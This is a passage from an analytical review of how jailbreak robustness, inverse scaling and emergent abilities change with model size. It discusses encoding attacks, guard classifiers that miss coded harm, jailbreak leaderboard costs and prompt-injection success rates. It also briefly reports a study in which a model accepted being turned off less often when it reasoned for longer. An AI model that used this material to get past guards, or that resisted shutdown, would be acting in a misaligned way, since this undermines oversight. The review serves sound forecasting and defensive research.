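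Larger models also coped better with a slightly different attack. After training against strings at the end of a text, they mostly resisted strings placed 90% of the way through it, while smaller models improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted strings at the beginning. If safety training on plain requests works similarly, a larger model might extend it to requests written in a simple code but not to those in a very strange one.

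The effect of the attacker's compute was more predictable. Attack success rose smoothly as attackers used more compute, whether or not the model had adversarial training. A developer could therefore run an attack with little compute and extrapolate to its success rate on the same model with much more. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) applies the same approach to jailbreaks, measuring four kinds of attack by the compute they use.

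Howe and colleagues combined the two sides by asking how much compute an attacker needs to fool a Pythia spam classifier 2% of the time. If the defender spends $D$ on adversarial training, the trend lines on their logarithmic plot amount to

$$A = K D^{s}, \qquad s < 1$$

where $A$ is the compute the attacker needs and $K$ depends on the size of the model. Suppose $s$ is 0.5. A defender who spends four times as much then forces the attacker to spend only twice as much. The exponent was below 1 at every size they studied, so if both sides double their spending, the attacker gains.

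But the lines also shifted in the defender's favour as models grew. If that continues, attacking a large enough model with adversarial training would take more compute than defending it. This is a reasonable argument for long-run optimism about attacks of this type, but a weak basis for a forecast, because it extends a trend from models of at most 12 billion parameters. The exponent was also even worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training, and real attackers can switch attacks.

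### Is an equally capable guard enough?

Developers often place safeguard classifiers around a model, so the model's lead over its safeguards might be the one that matters. The UK AI Security Institute points out that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it can read an encoding that its monitor can't.

Huang and colleagues expected a guard to work properly against bijection learning only if it was as capable as the model it protected. To test this, they had three models guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one at a time. Each guard read the whole conversation and judged whether the input or the output was harmful. The attacker had six tries per request. They also sent 100 harmless encoded requests.

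| Guard | Attack success | Harmless coded requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | |
| GPT-4o-mini | About 65% | 12% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Near zero | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 64% | None |

The Sonnet guard was the same model as the target, so it was exactly as capable, and it tripled the cost of running the system. Yet it lowered attack success by only 10 percentage points, compared with 9 for the GPT-4o-mini guard. Allowing six tries makes any guard look worse, because the attacker needs to get past it only once, but that isn't the main reason the drop was so small. If every try had the same independent chance of success, the Sonnet guard would have cut that chance from about 20% to 16%, stopping only about a fifth of the answers that otherwise succeeded.

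Equal capability did help with harmless requests. The Sonnet guard blocked none of them, presumably because it could read them. So a guard may need to match the target's capability to tell coded messages apart, but the experiment doesn't support the idea that matching it is enough. A guard must also recognise harm in what it reads, and these guards were general-purpose models that had been instructed to look for unsafe content but not trained to recognise it in coded messages.

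The guard makes a difference only in conversations where the target has failed to refuse. Because the target and guard are the same model, the guard is also likely to judge those conversations badly. An equally capable guard from another developer might have caught more of them.

The Sonnet guard missed much of the harm it was asked to look for, which is some evidence that encoding attacks work by overloading the model. But a guard doesn't have to compose an answer in code, so it should have been less overloaded than the target, and it still did badly.

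The Haiku guard in effect banned requests written in the code. Huang and colleagues describe its results as overrefusal, but all the harmless requests in the experiment were in code too. Few ordinary users write to a chatbot in a newly invented alphabet, so a developer might accept that ban if the guard still allowed requests in plain English. The experiment didn't test whether it would. Noticing that a message is in a strange code takes much less skill than reading it, so a weak guard can protect a strong model if the developer is willing to refuse everything the guard can't read.

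Training matters as well, since most of the jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues collected, which were mainly ciphers, fail against Anthropic's purpose-built classifiers.

### Safeguards on released models

Attacks on a single model provide the clearest evidence that safeguards can matter more than capability. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute needed about five hours to find a universal jailbreak (one that works across many requests) for biological misuse, but only ten minutes for another type of misuse. The model was equally capable in both cases, but developers often add monitors designed to detect only biological misuse.

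Some models take much longer to jailbreak than others. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. For two recent models from different companies, it took 30 minutes and about five hours. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) attributes the improvement mainly to effort and investment rather than to smarter models, but concedes that hours of expert time are a rough measure. The institute had nonetheless broken every system it had tested by then, and Davies expects attackers to keep improving along with defenders.

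In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI published a more systematic comparison, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The team collected 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks and tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 chosen by an experienced tester. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. The costs below are for random search with FAR.AI's own tools. The lower bound of $14,000 comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

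| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The attacker's skill made a large difference on the two weaker systems. On Grok 4.5, 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. On the two stronger systems, the expert found no more universal jailbreaks than random search did.

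Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences. The leaderboard alone can't prove this, because it tests finished products from outside and the most robust products may also contain the most capable models. Comparing two versions of Grok helps separate the effects of safeguards and capability. The expert combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more, in each of the other four areas. A safeguard aimed at biology would explain this pattern better than a general gain in capability, which should not have helped in biology alone.

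High capability also did not guarantee robustness in a competition that tested 13 models against prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a highly capable model. Participants chose which models to attack and attacked some more than others, so small differences between models mean little, but a seventeenfold difference is hard to explain by uneven effort.

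Timm and colleagues used only fixed attacks, and they expect adaptive ones to do better against the most robust systems. A model that scores zero on the leaderboard, having resisted all 1,500 combinations, could therefore still be vulnerable to an attacker who tailors a code to it. Similarly, the Claude models of 2024 resisted most older encodings but not bijection learning.

### Which trend to extend

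These results call for different forecasts depending on the attack:

| Attack to forecast | What to extrapolate |
|---|---|
| A fixed code | How well successive models read the code, and how often they comply with what they read |
| A code tuned to the target | The hardest code that each model can use, and how often it complies in codes near that limit |
| Prompts written by a language model | The gap between the target and the best attacker likely to exist by then |
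| Strings found by computation | The attacker's compute relative to the defender's spending on adversarial training, for a model of the expected size |
| Any attack on a released product | The time or cost of finding a jailbreak, separately for each developer and type of harm |

The parameter count appears only once, for strings found by computation, and even there it matters mainly in combination with adversarial training.

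The time it takes to break a released product's safeguards is probably the hardest measure to extrapolate, because it can jump when a developer adds a new layer of defence. The rise from ten minutes to seven hours would have been very hard to predict from earlier models' capabilities. The developer's staff would have had a much better chance, since they knew what they were about to deploy. An outsider has to guess how much the company will invest, and in which areas.

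This investment helps little once a developer publishes a model's parameters. Attackers can then switch off the classifiers and cheaply remove the model's tendency to refuse. The UK AI Security Institute jailbroke one such model in about 20 minutes. A forecaster should assume that such a model will comply with nearly any request, and should extrapolate its capabilities.

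## What did the search for inverse scaling find, and did the trends last?

A language model learns to predict what people write, and people write many false things. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) reasoned that a model should therefore repeat popular misconceptions more often as it gets better at predicting text. They called these errors imitative falsehoods and the trend inverse scaling, meaning that performance on a task gets worse as scale increases.

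TruthfulQA tested models on 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that you smash a mirror, and the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. The best model tested gave true answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person.

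The smallest model's reply counted as truthful because the scoring accepted any answer that avoided a false claim. Small models could therefore score well by saying nothing useful. Similarly, models too weak to read a cipher seem to resist encoding attacks. But evasive answers can't be the whole explanation, since larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they couldn't be evasive. Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on these questions. So the misconceptions, rather than the wording, probably caused the larger models' worse results on the original questions.

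The paper forecasts that making GPT-3 or GPT-J five times larger probably would not help much, and that combining scale with fine-tuning or better prompts would probably help more.

### A contest for tasks that get worse

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find more tasks on which larger models do worse, and reported the results in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). Entrants submitted at least 300 examples of a task, an argument for why it mattered and a plot of how GPT-3 models scored on it. The organisers then ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, in case a result was specific to GPT-3. The models' training compute ranged from 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The organisers also paid people to answer a sample of each winning task, and their answers matched the intended ones at least 98% of the time.

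The contest drew 99 submissions over two rounds. Eleven won third prizes of $5,000 each, but none won a second prize or the $100,000 grand prize, in part because many of the tasks did not show convincingly that failing them would matter in the real world.

McKenzie and colleagues sorted the eleven winners by four proposed causes:

- A strong prior, where the model prefers text it has memorised to the instructions in the prompt. Memo Trap asks for a famous saying with a new ending, such as absence making the heart grow "heavy". Larger models more often finish it with "fonder".
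- Unwanted imitation of mistakes in the training data. In Modus Tollens, the model learns that if John has a pet, he has a dog, and that he has no dog. It then has to say whether it follows that he has no pet. People often get this kind of inference wrong.
- A distractor task, which is easier than the real task and resembles it. NeQA asks what a beagle is *not* a type of, and larger models more often choose "dog" over "pigeon".
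- Misleading examples, which are correct but also fit a wrong rule. Hindsight Neglect belongs here.

### Hindsight neglect, step by step

Each Hindsight Neglect prompt begins with ten worked examples in which the question is whether someone was right to take a bet. In one, Michael has a 91% chance of losing $900 and a 9% chance of winning $5. He plays and loses. The expected value of the bet is 0.91 × (−900) + 0.09 × 5 = −$818.55, so the answer is no. In another, David has a 30% chance of losing $5 and a 70% chance of winning $250, for an expected value of $173.50. He plays and wins, and the answer is yes. In all ten examples, the player wins when the expected value is positive and loses when it is negative.

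The final question breaks this link. David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, an expected loss of $46.70, but he wins. The right answer is still no, but a model that has learned the rule "say yes if the bettor won" answers yes.

Suppose a model weighs the odds on a share $v$ of the questions, follows the outcome on a share $o$, and guesses on the rest. Weighing the odds always gives the right answer and following the outcome always gives the wrong one, so

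$$\text{accuracy} = v + \frac{1 - v - o}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{v - o}{2}$$

The accuracy of the models in the contest started at about 50% and fell below that at around 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Accuracy also fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 got 100%, although extending the trend would have predicted an even lower score.

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured how performance changed with the size of Google's PaLM models. (Jason Wei is not the Wei who co-wrote *Jailbroken*.) PaLM scored 46.7% with 1 billion parameters, 20.0% with 8 billion, 44.8% with 62 billion and 88.3% with 540 billion. They call this pattern U-shaped scaling, in which performance worsens with scale and then improves.

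Wei and colleagues offer an explanation that extends the idea of a distractor task, though they call it speculative and did not test it. In their account, a small model can do neither the real task nor the distractor, so it guesses. A medium model can do only the distractor, which here means identifying who won, and it scores worse than guessing. A large model can do the real task and ignores the distractor.

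If they are right, models with similar scores can be answering in very different ways. The 1-billion- and 62-billion-parameter models scored within two points of each other, so a tester with only those two scores would have seen no trend. But the smaller model was probably guessing, while the larger one could have been answering based on the odds on 45% of the questions and based on the outcome on the other 55%.

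### How many of the declines continued?

The largest PaLM model took about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. The table gives PaLM's accuracy in percent on each winning task, except for Prompt Injection, where it gives the loss (lower is better). Of the tasks not yet described, Resisting Correction requires the model to copy a sentence that contains an error, and Redefine gives a familiar symbol a new meaning. In Pattern Match Suppression, the model must end a repeating pattern unexpectedly, and in Sig Figs it must round to significant figures instead of decimal places. Into the Unknown tests whether it can identify which new fact would help answer a question. In Repetitive Algebra, it must solve a simple equation that follows several others, most of which have the same answer.

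| Task | Proposed cause | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | Trend, according to Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Strong prior | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap | Strong prior | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | U-shaped |
| Redefine | Strong prior | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | Inverse |
| Prompt Injection (loss) | Strong prior | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | Inverse |
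| Modus Tollens | Unwanted imitation | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | U-shaped |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Distractor task | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | Inverse |
| NeQA | Distractor task | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs | Distractor task | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | U-shaped |
| Into the Unknown | Distractor task | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | Inverse |
| Hindsight Neglect | Misleading examples | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | U-shaped |
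| Repetitive Algebra | Misleading examples | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | Positive |

Only four of the eleven tasks kept the label "inverse", so a forecaster who expected every decline to continue would have been wrong about the other seven. But the labels don't show that the 540-billion-parameter model still did worse than the 1-billion-parameter model on eight of the eleven tasks. It did better only on Sig Figs, Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra. McKenzie and colleagues make a similar point about three of the tasks in the U-shaped group.

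Of the four "inverse" tasks, only Redefine clearly declined between 62 and 540 billion parameters. Into the Unknown was flat, Pattern Match Suppression stayed near zero and Prompt Injection improved a little. Across all eleven tasks, the 540-billion-parameter model did clearly worse than the 62-billion-parameter model on one, but worse than the smallest model on eight.

The Modus Tollens row also shows that a small model's score can be misleading. The right answer to every question in that dataset is yes, so the 1-billion-parameter model's 100% probably reflects a tendency to say yes. If so, the falling half of the "U" doesn't show a decline in logical reasoning.

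Small changes to the prompt also altered the trends. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example, none of the four tasks still showed inverse scaling. When the example also included step-by-step reasoning, the largest model's accuracy rose to 83.4% on Into the Unknown and 89.0% on NeQA. Today's reasoning models write out such steps without an example, so the original curves may reflect a way of using models that is becoming less common.

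GPT-4 did well on Into the Unknown and almost perfectly on Modus Tollens and Repetitive Algebra, but it scored below every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap.

### Does the cause predict a reversal?

McKenzie and colleagues thought that distractor tasks and misleading examples were good candidates for a reversal, because a capable enough model can identify the real task. They found strong priors and unwanted imitation harder to predict, because a larger model might learn when to follow the prompt over its memory, or its memory might get stronger.

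This distinction does not help predict the labels in the table. Four of the six tasks in the first group and three of the five in the second have a label other than "inverse". The distinction does better if a reversal requires the largest model to beat the smallest. Three of the first six tasks pass that test, and none of the other five do. A split that clean would happen by chance about 12% of the time, and the paper's authors had already seen the PaLM results when they proposed the distinction. GPT-4's failure on Memo Trap does fit the distinction, though, since that task involves a strong prior.

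A deeper problem with using the distractor account for forecasting is that if a task is still getting worse, one can always say that the model isn't large enough yet. Wei and colleagues name a possible distractor for all eleven tasks, including those that did not reverse. To predict when a task will reverse, a forecaster would have to estimate how much capability the intended task needs, and McKenzie and colleagues say that nobody knows how to predict the scale at which a given task will reverse.

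Post-training can also reverse a trend, whatever its cause. According to McKenzie and colleagues, earlier work found that reinforcement learning from human feedback reversed inverse scaling on common misconceptions, roughly as the TruthfulQA paper had suggested fine-tuning could. But the same kind of training made the decline on Resisting Correction steeper, so it doesn't reliably help.

Performance can also get worse within a single training run. In *Emergent Inabilities*, Michaelov and Bergen (2023) tested eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points during training. They used ten of the prize tasks and two multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA. On five of the twelve tasks, accuracy clearly fell during training, and it fell faster in larger models. On three more, only the largest model or models showed signs of decline. The 12-billion-parameter model was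 among the best at Resisting Correction until its score dropped late in training.

The four causes did not distinguish the tasks on which performance worsened from those on which it didn't. Because the largest Pythia model is far smaller than PaLM 540B, this study can't show whether the declines would have reversed in larger models.

### Longer reasoning

Since 2024, developers have also improved models by letting them reason for longer before they answer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In one, the prompt mentions two objects, such as an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability, and then asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right with little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% when it reasoned at length.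 The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 changed less.

The researchers varied the length of reasoning by asking a model for more or less of it, and by letting the model reason freely five times on the same question and comparing its shorter attempts with its longer ones. The second method produced the largest drop, from 70% to 30% for DeepSeek R1 when the prompt contained five distractions. Its results are also harder to interpret, since a model may reason for longer because it is already confused. R1 showed no such drop when the researchers asked for more or less reasoning.

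In a separate experiment, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. When Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Giving it a few solved examples largely fixed this. Training can also help. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) found that after training that rewarded good reasoning steps, longer reasoning improved performance instead of reducing it.

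 The best accuracy in that study of audio models, 77.1%, came with only about 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

Gema and colleagues found that performance on the prize tasks, which had fallen as models grew, hardly fell with longer reasoning, so a decline with model size doesn't imply a decline with reasoning length. They also ran 15 tests of attitudes that could make an advanced AI dangerous. In one, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47% as the model reasoned for longer. The share rose slightly for o3, from 72% to 76%, and barely changed for R1. The researchers picked out this test because its trends were clear, and most of the others were flat or noisy. These results are a good reason to test models at several reasoning lengths, but weak evidence that longer reasoning generally makes them less safe.

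### Declines on ordinary benchmarks

The contest rewarded people for finding tasks on which larger models do worse, so its results can't show how common such tasks are. Two studies from 2026 instead looked for tasks in standard benchmarks where scores fall as models grow.

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, compared 31 models on 1,485 problems. On 115 of them (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than models with at least 70 billion. Larger models did better on 715. Hakim suspected that long responses lead large models away from correct answers, and asked seven models to answer the 115 problems briefly. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, which cut their deficit against the small models from 44.2 to 14.8 percentage points. The large models moved ahead on two of the five benchmarks.

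*On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) studied 19 models that take both images and text. It compared every pair of models within each of four families on every type of question, making 10,434 comparisons. In each comparison, it counted the questions that only the smaller model got right and subtracted those that only the larger one got right. The smaller model led by at least five questions in 375 comparisons (3.6%), with a median lead of eight.

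Step-by-step reasoning brought that median down to zero, but the smaller model still led by at least five in 96 of the 375 cases, about a quarter. This happened most often on tests of visual perception. The median fell partly because the smaller model became less accurate, which it did in 251 cases.

Both studies probably overstate how much changing the prompt helped. They selected problems on which large models had done badly, and some of those failures will have been due to chance, so almost any new prompt would have fixed them. A fairer test would try a second prompt that changes the wording without asking for brevity or reasoning. Hakim calls the two-thirds reduction an upper bound because the large models in that experiment were chosen partly for their tendency to overthink. The two reversals are also based on only 13 and 11 problems.

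The vision study suggests that most of these declines are local dips. When Saxena and colleagues compared only the smallest and largest model in each family, the smallest scored at least five points higher in 9 of 666 comparisons (1.4%). In one family of eight models, accuracy on a set of engineering questions rose from 27.6% in the smallest model to 62.1% in the second largest, then fell back to 27.6% in the largest. A forecaster who had seen only the seven smaller models would have had no reason to expect that drop.

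### Would an attack reverse too?

Prompt Injection is the prize task closest to an attack. The prompt tells the model to repeat or capitalise sentences and to ignore any instructions in them, and one of the sentences then contains an instruction. The smallest models couldn't even copy the sentences. Loss on the correct output fell as training compute increased to about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP and models became able to copy. With more compute, it rose again in every series as models began to follow the planted instruction.

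This inverted U is more dangerous for a developer than a U, because tests on models below 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP would have shown steady improvement. Some of the highest losses came from large models with extra training to follow instructions, the skill the attack exploits. If PaLM's losses use natural logarithms, they correspond to typical probabilities of about 74%, 17%, 11% and 18% for the correct output. The rise to 18% may indicate a small recovery.

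McKenzie and colleagues expected prompt injection to keep getting worse with scale unless developers trained models to tell instructions from other text. In a competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported in 2026, strong models differed widely in how vulnerable they were, which suggests that training now matters more than scale for this failure.

Trends for attacks may be less likely to reverse on their own than trends for exam questions. In Hindsight Neglect, the right answer takes more skill than the wrong one, since weighing the odds is harder than noticing who won, so greater capability eventually favours the right answer. With an encoded harmful request, the model has to read the code whether it refuses or complies, and complying takes more skill because the model also has to produce a useful answer. There is therefore no particular reason to expect better decoding to make the model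 switch to refusing.

Capability could still help indirectly, because a model that reads a code easily may recognise the request as one it was trained to refuse. But this works only if the model has strong refusals, which the Gemini models attacked with bijection learning seemed to lack. An attacker can also switch to a harder code, whereas the questions in Hindsight Neglect stayed the same when GPT-4 learned to answer them.

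## Are sudden jumps in ability real, or produced by the metric?

Some abilities seem to be missing from a series of models and then appear in the next larger one, rather than improving steadily or getting worse with scale. Adding three-digit numbers is a well-known case. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, cite results in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

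*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the usual definition of this pattern, which is that an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance stays close to random guessing up to some critical scale and then rises well above chance, so extending the trend from smaller models would not have predicted the rise. The paper's examples include two tasks that resemble decoding: recovering a word from its scrambled letters, and converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling.

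Experts have misread flat scores before. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing on a test of what words mean in context. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. PaLM later beat guessing on the test at 540 billion parameters, without the change they had proposed. The scale needed to beat guessing also varies between models. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which PaLM did so with 62 billion parameters, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and Google's LaMDA with 137 billion did not.

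### How steady progress can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that most of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Their derivation starts from the scaling law for loss. Suppose the loss per token, $\ell$, falls as a power law in the number of parameters $N$:

$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha < 0$$

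By the definition of loss, the probability that the model gives to the right token is then

$$p(N) = e^{-\ell(N)}$$

which rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose the answer is $L$ tokens long and the researcher gives credit only if every token is right. If errors are independent, then

$$\text{exact match}(N) \approx p(N)^L = e^{-L\,\ell(N)}$$

A researcher who instead counts how many tokens are wrong gets about $L\,(1 - p(N))$, which falls steadily. The table shows both scores for invented models whose loss halves with every tenfold increase in size.

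| Parameters | Loss per token | One token right | Wrong tokens out of 5 | All 5 right | All 20 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.0 | 37% | 3.2 | 0.7% | 0.0000002% |
| 10 billion | 0.5 | 61% | 2.0 | 8% | 0.005% |
| 100 billion | 0.25 | 78% | 1.1 | 29% | 0.7% |
| 1 trillion | 0.125 | 88% | 0.6 | 54% | 8% |
| 10 trillion | 0.0625 | 94% | 0.3 | 73% | 29% |

The last column has the same values as the one before it, shifted down two rows. In this model, a longer answer delays the rise without making it steeper on a logarithmic axis, so there is a longer stretch in which the language model improves while its score stays at zero.

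The size of the test matters too. A model with a true exact-match rate of 0.7% has about an even chance of scoring zero on 100 questions, so a researcher could easily record the ability as absent.

The three-digit sums fit this account fairly well. If each answer has three digits and the model gets each one right independently, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to per-digit accuracies of 22%, 43% and 93%. The share of correct sums rose by about 6 percentage points per doubling in model size between the first two models and by 19 between the last two, which looks like a sudden jump. But per-digit accuracy rose by about 19 points per doubling and then 13, so progress slowed on that measure.

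### Testing the argument

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested four GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When they scored whole answers, ability seemed to jump for answers of four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the token changes needed to correct an answer, performance improved smoothly. They then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model got more problems exactly right than chance would predict. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula predicts.

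"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" analysed published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, because most of the other models that supposedly had emergent abilities couldn't be queried. Over 92% of the claimed cases appeared under two metrics: exact string match and multiple-choice grade, which gives 1 if the right option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. LaMDA's outputs were available, so the paper rescored its multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth, and the jumps disappeared.

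The 92% would be weaker evidence if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics anyway. The rescoring is better evidence because it changes only the metric. But four GPT-3 models are very few for judging whether a curve is smooth, especially when the largest is 26 times the size of the next largest.

Berti and colleagues have several objections to the view that the metric produces the jumps. If a model answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724, edit distance counts one wrong token, although the answer is off by 7,000. Some of the plots look smooth partly because accuracy is on a logarithmic axis, where a rise from 10% to 100% takes up the same space as one from 1% to 10%. The test for emergence on BIG-Bench was also strict, requiring the gap between the best and worst scores to be more than 100 times the typical step between neighbouring models. Berti and colleagues would accept 20 times,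 although their own example of a jump, with scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, reaches only 8.5 times.

Partial credit did not remove every jump in the original study either. Wei and colleagues rescored three tasks with all the metrics that BIG-Bench provides, and each still showed a jump. Some of those metrics are nonlinear, so this doesn't settle whether the jumps are real. They also measured loss on six emergent tasks and found that it improved even among models whose scores were no better than chance. Small models were therefore making progress that didn't show up in their scores. In the phonetic and unscrambling tasks, though, the loss curve bent at about the scale where the score jumped, so progress on those tasks seems to have sped up as well.

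### Decoding a long message

The metric argument applies directly to encoding attacks. Suppose a model has to decode a 200-character message and gets each character right with the same independent probability. The table gives the chance that it makes no errors and the chance that it makes at most five.

| Accuracy per character | No errors | Five errors or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 0.0004% | 1.8% |
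| 96% | 0.03% | 19% |
| 98% | 1.8% | 79% |
| 99% | 13% | 98% |
| 99.5% | 37% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 82% | over 99.9% |

A model that decodes 98% of characters correctly gets an average of 196 right in a 200-character message, but a tester who requires perfect decoding would say that it can't read the code and that a model at 99.9% can. If the tester had counted correct characters, they would have seen the change coming several models earlier.

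Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge that errors are not independent, although their formula treats them as if they were. A model that has learned the wrong substitute for one letter will get that letter wrong every time, and may make no other mistakes. A model might also decode half of all messages perfectly and get 96% of the characters right in the other half. Its average accuracy per character would be 98%, but it would decode about 50% of messages without an error, not the 1.8% expected if errors were independent. To predict how often a model decodes a whole message correctly, a tester therefore needs to know how the errors cluster as well as the average accuracy per character.

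Models can also cope with some decoding errors. Requests with the words spelled backwards, for instance, often worked on Gemini 1.5 Flash even though it rarely decoded them exactly. In the table, tolerating five errors makes the jump steeper and moves it to weaker models. With no errors allowed, raising the success rate from 1.8% to 82% takes a twentyfold cut in the error rate, from 2% to 0.1%. With five allowed, a threefold cut, from 6% to 2%, raises the success rate from 1.8% to 79%. A tester who requires perfect decoding is therefore likely to forecast the danger too late.

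Edit distance is a better measure here than in arithmetic, because a sentence with one wrong letter is usually still readable, while one wrong digit can make a sum useless.

### Thresholds that survive a smoother metric

The best-known evidence against the metric argument comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, saved copies throughout training, and tested the copies on 12 tasks. Models with the same pretraining loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight tasks, performance improved smoothly from the start. The other four tasks were two sets of exam questions (MMLU and the Chinese C-Eval) and a set of school maths problems, tested in two languages. On these, the models did no better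 than guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, and then they improved.

Du and colleagues therefore propose defining emergence by loss instead of size. They call an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. The value of 2.2 depends on their training text and how they split it into tokens, so it can't be applied to another developer's models.

To check whether the metric had produced the threshold, Du and colleagues rescored the two exams with the probability of the right answer and with the Brier score (lower is better). The probability of the right answer also stayed flat until loss reached the threshold. The Brier score improved before that point, but they argue that this improvement didn't reflect a gain in ability. If the right answers are spread evenly across four options, a model that always puts 100% on option A has an average Brier score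 of 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Neither model's answers depend on the questions, so a fall from 1.5 to 0.75 shows only that the model has become less overconfident.

They make the same point about the LaMDA results. On the four tasks where the jump had seemed to disappear under the Brier score, they calculate that only the largest model did better than uniform guessing. They had to assume how the original paper scaled its scores, but if they are right, the smooth line there partly shows small models spreading their probability more evenly across the possible answers.

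This is a good reply for multiple-choice questions, and Snell and colleagues also saw emergence on MMLU and on a test of common sense when they scored probabilities. But Du and colleagues did not rescore the maths problems, so the reply doesn't address all of the original argument. The metric argument is strongest for those problems, which require a chain of steps and an exactly right answer.

The curve they found also bends and then climbs gradually, rather than jumping from nothing to mastery. This hardly helps a forecaster, because the flat stretch hides a future ability however gently the curve rises afterwards.

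Researchers have also found abrupt changes in loss itself. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Gu and colleagues that mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. Below a critical share of biographies, the model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Model size had a similar threshold, and both thresholds appeared in the loss on held-out text. Similarly, smaller models might learn almost nothing about a code that is rare in their training text, while a somewhat larger one learns it well. Gu and colleagues did not test codes, however.

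Abilities may jump suddenly because networks learn some skills in discrete pieces. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) finds sudden rises in the probability of the right token, both during training and across model sizes. It traces them to the abrupt learning of attention patterns, which determine what earlier text a model uses to predict the next token. Transplanting a few attention heads, the components that implement these patterns, could produce an ability before it arose naturally. Larger models learned the patterns sooner on average.

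Sudden gains in individual skills would be consistent with a smooth scaling law if a model learned thousands of small skills at different times. Its average loss would fall smoothly even though it learned each skill abruptly.

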